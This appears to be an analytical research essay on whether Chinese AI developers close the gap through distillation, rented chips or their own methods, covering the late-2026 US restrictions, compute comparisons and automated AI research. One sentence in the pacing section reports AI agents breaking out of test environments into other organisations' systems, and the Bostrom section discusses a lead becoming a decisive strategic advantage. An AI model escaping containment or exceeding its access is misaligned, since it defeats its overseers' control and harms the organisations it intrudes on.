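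The American government has endorsed the accusations. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency named the four companies above plus StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. MeriTalk reports that the agencies estimate the scale at billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

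#### What Chinese documents describe

For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, published by AsiaOne on 17 November 2026, Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, with companies selling software to automate it. The government documents promote distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instructions to distil American models.

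In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which AsiaOne carried in August as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers doing similar work.

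These documents are better evidence that the practice is common than the companies' accusations are, because the people doing it wrote them. We can learn less from them about how Chinese developers reached the frontier, since the projects Reuters describes mostly transfer particular skills into small models, often from old teacher models. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan, for example, still used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, in a February 2026 paper.

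#### The replies

DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge by denying that R1 copied OpenAI's reasoning examples. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that V3's pre-training used only ordinary web pages and e-books. DeepSeek added that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Any model trained on recent web pages may do the same.

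Alibaba had not commented on the June letter when the state newspaper *Global Times* covered it in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses the technique. Particle.news' *White House Says China Is Running 'Industrial-Scale' Campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the White House's charge as baseless. At a private meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, an American official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

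### How much of the catching up it explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed in on American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and listed distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that the American lead was six to nine months and could have been 12 to 18 without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). He gave no calculation, but the lag formula shows how much compute distillation would have to save. If the compute needed for a given score falls threefold a year and the follower's own compute quadruples each year, distillation would have to cut the compute a follower needs by a factor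 of 3.5 to 6.4 to account for the extra six to nine months, which is in line with Epoch AI's "several-fold". If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the factor would have to be between 6 and 16, which is probably too high. Chhabra's estimate is therefore possible, but only if Chinese developers get nearly all the benefit distillation can offer.

The timing of Chinese developers' catch-up doesn't fit well with distillation as the main cause. By SCSP's rough reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before late 2024, the earliest date in the agencies' account, and the gap widened while the alleged campaigns were under way. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and other things changed too, including each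 side's compute. SCSP cautions that the narrowing doesn't show what caused it, and credits Chinese developers with real engineering gains.

Claude Fable 5 came out only five weeks before Kimi K3, so Lambert thinks training on its outputs probably had no effect on K3 or on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, though it could help later models. He expects distillation to matter less over time because reinforcement learning contributes a growing share of final performance. He thinks distillation is most useful when a developer enters a field where it has almost no data, such as research-level physics, and needs some good examples to start from.

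Lambert and Beren both work for organisations that train on other models' outputs, so they have a stake in the question. But their account fits the experiments better than the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese progress. Distillation probably reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold at best, and most of that saving comes at the start.

A follower would lose less from being cut off from the leader if it had other teachers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a cutoff would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers most, since large technology companies have data from their own products. Lambert writes that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, and may be easier to learn from than closed ones.

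## The restrictions of late 2026 as a test

If followers catch up with less compute because good methods are public, losing access to American chips and models should hardly slow them. If they depend on that access, their lags should grow. In the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers began to lose some of both. OpenAI and Anthropic made it harder to train on their models' outputs, and on 19 November the US Commerce Department restricted the renting of advanced American chips outside China. This is a poor experiment because two things changed at once, but it bears more directly on why followers catch up than past trends do.

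### What the chip rule restricts

American export controls already limited which chips companies could ship to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in other countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were also decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

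The rule works through the supplier of the chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to Chinese companies, including foreign subsidiaries of companies with a Chinese parent. The rule also covers data centres that already have the chips and later start serving such customers.

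"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would perform $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in 90 days, about 70% of what DeepSeek-V3 took in 2024. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, would take them just over a year. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments or a small model, but too few to match its leading rivals' current training runs in a reasonable time.

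The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. A company could perhaps rent smaller blocks of compute in unconnected places, but this would help more with experiments and serving users than with one large training run. The rule also tightens the conditions under which foreign factories can make advanced chips for designers that the United States hasn't approved, and adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

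The licence requirement has barely begun to take effect, however. Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Some seem to be acting before the deadline. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the rent for an Nvidia B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19 per GPU-hour. Losing Chinese customers would lower rents, though rents also change for other reasons.

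### The reported delays

On 26 November Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the companies, that both restrictions were slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

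The rule took effect only a week before the report, so it can't explain much of the delay so far. The remaining explanations are the safeguards or something unrelated to the United States. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as the model Z.ai was selling at the time, and a first training run at a new size can easily go wrong.

Moonshot depends more on foreign chips because it rents computing power abroad to train its models. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 at around the middle of 2027. The cutoff hasn't happened, and the forecast is fairly mild. If compute alone set the pace, a doubled interval would mean Moonshot could find about half as much compute elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, adds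 that the company is trying to rent more in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed the company's work and that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. In September, Anthropic had linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, up from the 3.4 million it announced in February. If those figures are right, Moonshot lost a large source of training data. But if it can switch to other leaders' models, a small effect on its next model wouldn't show that distillation matters little.

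Z.ai's other release, GLM-5.4 on 23 November, suggests the opposite. Z.ai built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If so, better methods offset a good part of the pressure Z.ai faced on both chips and distillation, as the public-algorithms view predicts.

There are two reasons to discount this. The claim comes from Z.ai, which has reason to reassure shareholders about a late flagship. Parameter count is also a poor measure of training compute, because a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. A design that gets more out of each parameter by using it more often would save memory but not necessarily compute.

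#### The nine-month forecast

A day later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), an analysis for the hardware site Tom's Hardware, carried a more dramatic number in its headline: Chinese models may fall "up to nine months" behind. The headline doesn't identify who made the forecast or how the lag is measured, and the figures Reuters reported are about release dates, not lags. The number's origin is unclear, so it deserves little weight as a prediction.

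It wouldn't be a record anyway, since Chinese models have been as much as 14 months behind on the index kept by Epoch AI.

A slower release schedule could produce a lag of that length without any change in the quality of each model. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. With major releases every six months, Kimi K4 would come out in mid-January 2027, when K3.1 Pro's lag will have grown to about four and a half months. If K4 comes out in mid-July instead, the lag will have reached ten and a half months. Moonshot could shorten the lag with a smaller upgrade in between, like K3.1 Pro, and another Chinese developer could pass Moonshot in the meantime.

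### How the gap would change if the leaders slowed down

In the autumn of 2026 several American technology leaders, including Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, called for *pacing* the frontier, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute companies spend on it, while continuing to deploy AI. The worry is that China would use the time to catch up.

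The current lag is the wrong number for that worry, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They want to know how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. That depends on where Chinese capabilities come from, and they distinguish two kinds. *Homegrown capabilities* rest on domestic compute, talent and data. *US-derived capabilities* rest on smuggled chips, distillation from American models, purchased reinforcement learning environments, espionage, returning employees, and Chinese researchers' use of American models in their work.

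A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the split matters. Suppose the follower is $L$ months behind and normally advances as fast as the leader, so that its lag is steady. Let the leader slow to a fraction $s$ of its normal speed, and let a share $d$ of the follower's progress depend on the leader's, so that this part slows equally. The follower draws level after

$$T = \frac{L}{(1-d)(1-s)}$$

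months. With a six-month lag and a leader at half speed, a follower that needs nothing from the leader draws level in a year. If a third of its progress depends on the leader, it takes 18 months, and if two-thirds does, three years.

The real gap would probably close faster at first, because the follower could keep learning from models the leader has already released. That help would run out as the follower caught up. Overtaking the leader would then depend on the follower's own progress, so a slowdown could leave the two level for some time if that progress is weak.

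The split that tilmanr and Schaeffer use doesn't quite match the $d$ in this formula. Smuggled chips are US-derived, but they keep working at full speed if American developers slow down, as do practice environments that a company has already bought. But the value of distillation depends on how far ahead the teacher is. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation for a different reason, that it plausibly has a significant influence on Chinese models and is relatively easy to fix.

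The same distinction affects what we can learn from the restrictions. If safeguards stopped all distillation while the leaders continued at full speed, the follower would lose the share $d$ of its progress, and its lag would grow by $d$ months each month. If $d$ were a third, the lag would grow by four months a year. We could then use that growth to estimate how a follower would do during a slowdown. But losing chips also makes the lag grow, as the earlier calculation with frozen compute showed, and that growth doesn't measure how much the follower depends on the leader's progress. Attributing it to lost distillation would overstate that dependence and make a slowdown look safer than it is.

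Others have reached the same optimistic view of pacing from less precise evidence. The essay *America First* argues that Kimi K3 is borrowing something from American models, and that measures to pace American developers would therefore very plausibly slow open models elsewhere. It relies partly on a rough breakdown by the researcher Gavin Leech and admits to not knowing how confident Leech is in it. The essay also credits Chinese developers with several techniques that American companies have adopted, so the dependence is partly mutual. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, makes a narrower claim that is easier to accept, that a pause of about a month wouldn't give China the lead. Even a follower that needed nothing from the leader would gain only a month.

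Parrack thinks pacing is feasible mainly because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which could let it match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute. But he argues that much or all of the American lead in models could disappear overnight if China can distil those models, steal their weights or copy their algorithms. He sees time to improve security as one benefit of pacing, and thinks a slowdown should be combined with safeguards because a leader that slows without them is easier to catch.

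### What could make the test misleading

The evidence so far is one missed release date, one forecast and one company's claim about its own model, all from within a few weeks. The sources for the delays are anonymous. People at a company that is behind schedule have a reason to blame Washington, OpenAI and Anthropic have a reason to want their safeguards to look effective, and American officials have a reason to want the same for their rule. The Reuters report may still be right, and its details are specific enough to check later.

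The timing of leaders' releases also complicates the comparison. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. If leaders release less because of safety problems, followers' lags will look shorter, which could hide the effect of the restrictions. If a leader releases a model it has held back for months, the lags will jump even though no follower has slowed.

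Moonshot and Z.ai get their chips differently, so comparing them could help separate the effects of the two restrictions. Both have lost some access to American models, but Moonshot is far more exposed to the chip rule. If Kimi K4 is delayed until mid-2027 while Z.ai returns to its normal pace, limited compute is the more likely cause of the delay. The comparison is imperfect because Z.ai's launch may also depend on overseas capacity, and its Chinese chips may cause other problems.

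A follower outside China would make a better control. Amazon, whose Ergo model was 175 days behind in December, can buy all the American chips it wants. If Chinese lags grow through 2027 and Amazon's lag doesn't, the chip rule probably explains a good part of the difference. If both grow, better safeguards or faster leaders are more likely explanations.

### Releases to watch in 2027

The date of GLM-5.5 will matter less than its scores and its training compute. If it comes out in the first quarter and is within about six months of the frontier, the safeguards will have delayed Z.ai without making it lose its place. An independent score for GLM-5.4 would show whether its new design can replace a model several times larger, and an estimate of its compute would show whether the design saves operations or only parameters.

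Kimi K4 is best compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the last model Moonshot finished before the rule. In a reply to Abu Baker, a commenter noted that K3.1 Pro scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, a score GPT-5.5 Pro had been the first to exceed exactly six months earlier. The baseline lag is therefore six months on that index but 64 days on the Progress Index, so any change has to be measured on a single index. Tests with hidden questions would be more reliable than either index, because a developer short of compute has more reason to tune its model to public questions.

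Whether Moonshot faces a cutoff or only paperwork will depend on how many licences the Commerce Department grants after 17 February. The department is taking comments on the rule until 19 January and could change the threshold.

Even a large effect will take time to detect. Suppose the restrictions halved the speed of Chinese progress from 19 November. Starting from six months, the lag on Epoch AI's index would reach nine months in May 2027 and ten in July, and similar lags have occurred on some tests without any new restrictions. A single late model in the spring would therefore be weak evidence of an effect. If several Chinese developers were all more than ten months behind by the autumn, that would be hard to explain without a loss of access.

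## When total compute could decide the outcome

A follower can match a leader's score with a fraction of the training compute, but developers use most of their chips for other things. They run experiments, serve customers and, increasingly, use their own models to do research. The argument that scale will decide who leads depends on these other uses, for which a follower can have far less compute even when it matches the leader's best score.

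### What the final run leaves out

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development (R&D), and only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of models it released. Epoch AI worked this out from figures that OpenAI showed investors, as reported by The Information and The New York Times. The figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI had spread over multiple years, so Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion.

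Epoch AI estimated spending on final training runs from the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. It estimated that GPT-4.5's run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, so that run probably accounts for most of the total for final runs. The rest of the R&D money paid for experiments, AI-written training data and models that were never released.

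Denain and Wu (2026) made the same estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
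| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs and 35 times as much on all R&D compute. Compared with Z.ai, it spent 18 times as much on final runs and 23 times as much on all R&D compute. The gaps were probably wider in 2025, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute that year. Spending is only a rough measure of how many operations were run, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

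A leader's final training run can shrink while its total compute grows. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, including experiments. Comparing only the final runs would have suggested that followers were catching up.

Among the leaders, though, the largest budget hasn't guaranteed the best model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training compute and $2.7 billion on running models in 2025. OpenAI committed about $50 billion for compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget, so Anthropic's 2025 compute budget was about two-fifths of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena ratings in March 2026. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year and the follower's own compute quadruples, the lag formula gives only about three months for a gap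 of that size. Slightly better methods could make up for that, but MiniMax's 35-fold gap is much harder to make up.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

The best recent evidence for China as a whole comes from satellite photographs. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. They used the type, size and number of cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much heat the buildings can remove, and so how much power the chips inside can draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips fill the racks. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B.

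That makes 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 1.1 million. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or between 3% and 13% if the interval is right.

Two data centers don't show how much compute two countries have in total, and several companies share Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users alongside SpaceX's own AI business. Cottier and Bye also think two other Chinese sites match or slightly exceed Horinger. But the gap between single sites matters for large training runs, and it isn't closing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there in early 2028, while Colossus 2 should have 1.8 million a year earlier.

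*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The main obstacle now is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of this memory in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

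Chinese developers have made up for this by renting foreign computing power through the cloud. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put the amount available to China at a million H100-equivalents in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's capacity, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out in October, before the American rule on renting chips abroad, and China stands to lose this compute if the rule works.

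Even so, the lag formula gives a lag of only about nine months for a 14-fold gap in training compute, and about ten and a half months for a 25-fold gap. Those lags are long by recent standards, but followers could still match each of the leader's scores eventually. The leader can pull away only if its extra compute gives it an advantage besides a better training run.

### Matching a score and matching a workforce

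A benchmark score describes what one copy of a model can do. What a developer can get done with the model also depends on how many copies it can run at once, which is limited by its chips:

$$W = \frac{N F u}{2 P v}$$

$W$ is the number of copies, $N$ is the number of chips, $F$ is each chip's peak speed, $u$ is the share of that speed the chips achieve, $P$ is the number of active parameters in the model, and $v$ is the number of tokens each copy produces per second. The 2 is the number of operations per active parameter per token.

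A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second and the chips run at 10% of peak speed (both numbers are invented), one H100 can run about 27 copies. A site like Horinger could then run about 2.2 million copies, and Colossus 2 about 30 million, or roughly 14 times as many. These totals depend heavily on the assumptions and are probably too high for agents that have to keep rereading long documents. The ratio depends only on the chips, as long as both sides run equally large models.

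A follower with a smaller model can run more copies on each chip. Since the cost of running a model with a given score has been falling about threefold a year, a follower that arrives eight months late needs about half as much compute per copy as the leader first did. But the leader can switch to a smaller model too.

Distillation lets a follower run more copies only if the student is smaller than the model the follower would otherwise have run. Stealing or downloading the leader's weights doesn't increase the number of copies, since the follower still needs chips to run them on.

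Extra compute can also make a model more capable, because a developer can let it think for longer or have it try many solutions and keep the best. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies use their own models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do.

The number of copies someone can run matters more for some concerns than for others. One copy may be enough for a criminal, and cyberattacks that cost $24 each don't require a data centre. A company selling AI labour, or a country that wants AI to run its factories and weapons programmes, needs millions of copies. Anthropic spent $2.7 billion running models in 2025 and earned about $4.5 billion in revenue, so a leader with more chips can also earn more to spend on the next model. Defenders also benefit from running more copies. Pilz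 and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their better models to find software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models, although in biotechnology the attacker may have the advantage.

### How automated research could widen a lead

AI workers can do AI research, and there the number of copies could affect the lead. Suppose a leader has a model good enough to do most of its researchers' work, and runs thousands of copies to propose ideas, write code and analyse experiments. They find better training methods, so the leader's next model is more capable, takes less compute to run, or both. The leader can then run more or better researchers on the same chips, and the cycle repeats.

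Whether each cycle is faster than the last depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought in 2025, put this into one number, $r$. It is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If $S$ is software efficiency, $K$ is the number of chips running AI researchers, and research effort is simply the number of copies, the growth rate of $S$ is proportional to

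$$K \, S^{\,1-1/r}$$

If $r$ is above 1, growth speeds up as $S$ rises, even with a fixed number of chips. If $r$ is below 1, progress slows because finding the next improvement gets harder faster than the workforce grows.

The table shows how this affects a lead if the leader's first doubling of software efficiency after automating research takes a month and the follower automates its own research six months later. These numbers are only illustrative.

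| $r$ | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Leader's software gain in the six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 14-fold |
| 1 | The same | 64-fold |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 590-fold |
| 2 | 29% shorter | Reaches the limits of software after 3.4 months |

Small differences in $r$ therefore determine whether a six-month lead is large or overwhelming. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also from 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden let $r$ vary between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, and assumed that full automation would at first multiply the speed of software progress by 2 to 32. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

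If a leader with a six-month lead makes three years of progress in one year while the follower continues at the old pace, the lead grows to two and a half years of old-pace progress.

The follower's smaller supply of chips then matters much more than it did for training. With the leader's model but a fourteenth of the chips, its first doubling would take 14 months instead of one if research speed were proportional to the number of researchers. But researchers get in one another's way, so 14 times as many don't make 14 times as many discoveries. If speed rises only with the square root of their number, the follower's first doubling takes about 3.7 months, and the leader would still pull away quickly.

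Nobody has measured $r$ well. Epoch AI notes that published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and that some assume the compute needed for a given capability falls only threefold a year. At Anson Ho's guess of tenfold, the same calculation would give an $r$ about twice as large, which would make a runaway more likely. But the faster estimates probably include gains that depend on scale, and developers can't get those without more compute. Forethought thinks scale-dependence could push the forecast either way, because researchers with much larger training runs might find methods that no one can find today.

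### Whether experiments hold the loop back

Eth and Davidson's argument treats research as thinking, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes chips. If they spend most of their time waiting for experiments, a million more of them won't help much. Economists describe this with a function that combines compute for experiments, $K_e$, with research labour, $L$:

$$R = \left(\alpha K_e^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

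$R$ is useful research, $\alpha$ is the weight on compute, and $\sigma$, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily labour can replace compute. When $\sigma$ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute for experiments, but when it is below 1, a shortage caps research however many researchers there are.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, so a company that could easily substitute compute for researchers should have bought much more compute per researcher. This approach gave a $\sigma$ of 2.58. When they instead measured compute by how many experiments near the size of the largest current training runs it was enough for, $\sigma$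 came out at about zero.

The two results lead to opposite forecasts. With equal weights on compute and labour, multiplying the number of researchers by 100 raises useful research about 35-fold if $\sigma$ is 2.58 and not at all if it is zero. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, adding researchers can at most double useful research. The data cover only four companies, and both results assume that companies chose their mix of compute and staff based on prices, which is doubtful for young companies that often couldn't get the chips they wanted.

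If $\sigma$ is high, a leader's progress could keep accelerating on its existing chips, and the follower's best hope is to automate research soon after the leader does. If $\sigma$ is near zero, that acceleration doesn't happen, and each side's progress depends on how many large experiments it can run. A follower with less compute is then slower too, but the leader's progress stays steady enough for the follower to stay close behind through published methods and distillation. The low estimate is therefore better for followers, although it makes compute the main limit on research.

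The increase in code written at AI companies doesn't settle this question. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, argued that if engineers spent half their time on non-coding work, and that work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that the bottleneck isn't strict or that much of the extra code is worth little. A commenter described the second possibility, in which a team can test more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

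### What METR found at Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, looked for the effect directly. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal benchmark results, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

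The twofold figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. It is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This is also evidence about followers, since Anthropic evidently believes that they lack some of its knowledge and could use it.

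In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. She writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

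METR's later tests give some reason to doubt the extrapolation. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. But a computer can check the answers to most of those tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to work on is a large part of research, and if models stay poor at it, humans will remain the bottleneck.

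A doubling of the leader's speed would take a while to show up in the lags that researchers measure. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader doubles its pace, and the follower keeps moving at the leader's old pace. For the next six months it repeats what the leader did before the change, so its lag stays at six months. After a year the lag is nine months, but the follower would need 18 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current level.

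Lags between public models haven't widened in this way so far. Mowshowitz dates the acceleration from October 2025, yet the leading open-weight model's lag on the Progress Index shrank between July and November 2026. Followers may have sped up as well, either by using their own AI researchers or by learning from the leader's. Or most of the acceleration may be in models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace.

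### How short a lead can be decisive

Nick Bostrom connected lag and speed in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether the first project to build a machine far more capable than humans would get a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. His answer depends on the length of the *takeoff*, the time from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If it takes hours or days, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it takes decades, many projects will go through it together, and none is likely to get far ahead. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen.

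He then looks at how long rivals have needed to copy important technologies. China kept the secret of making silk for thousands of years, and Europeans learned to make porcelain about a thousand years after the Chinese. The lags were far shorter in the Cold War, when two rich and determined rivals watched each other closely.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
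| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |

Today's AI lags of two to ten months are at the short end of this range. By Bostrom's argument, they would be decisive only in a takeoff of about the same length or shorter. At METR's current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles fewer than two times in six months. If it doubled every week, a six-month lead would amount to 26 doublings, a 67-million-fold difference if nothing else stopped the growth.

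The atomic bomb had the longest lag in the table, but that lag didn't lead to domination. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and didn't use it to stop the Soviet programme. Bostrom thinks the United States might have had a large enough advantage to dominate and chose not to use it, though he expects an AI to have fewer of the doubts that hold human governments back. The monopoly may also have been weaker than it looked, since the early arsenal was small.

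### What could keep rivals close

Several things could stop a leader from turning faster research into a lasting lead. One is that ideas leak. A follower that learns the leader's new methods gets the results of millions of AI researchers without running them, so the 14-month doubling in the earlier example applies only to a follower that discovers everything for itself. But leaks may become rarer, because Anthropic's redactions suggest that leaders will guard their methods more carefully as the methods become more valuable, and AI researchers don't spread ideas by publishing papers or changing jobs.

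Stolen weights would give a rival the leader's automated researchers at once, and so would an open-weight release at the same level. The thief could start its own automated research loop that day, but with fewer chips it would begin to fall behind again unless it kept stealing. How quickly it fell behind would depend on how much the leader's extra copies helped, which depends on the disputed value of $\sigma$.

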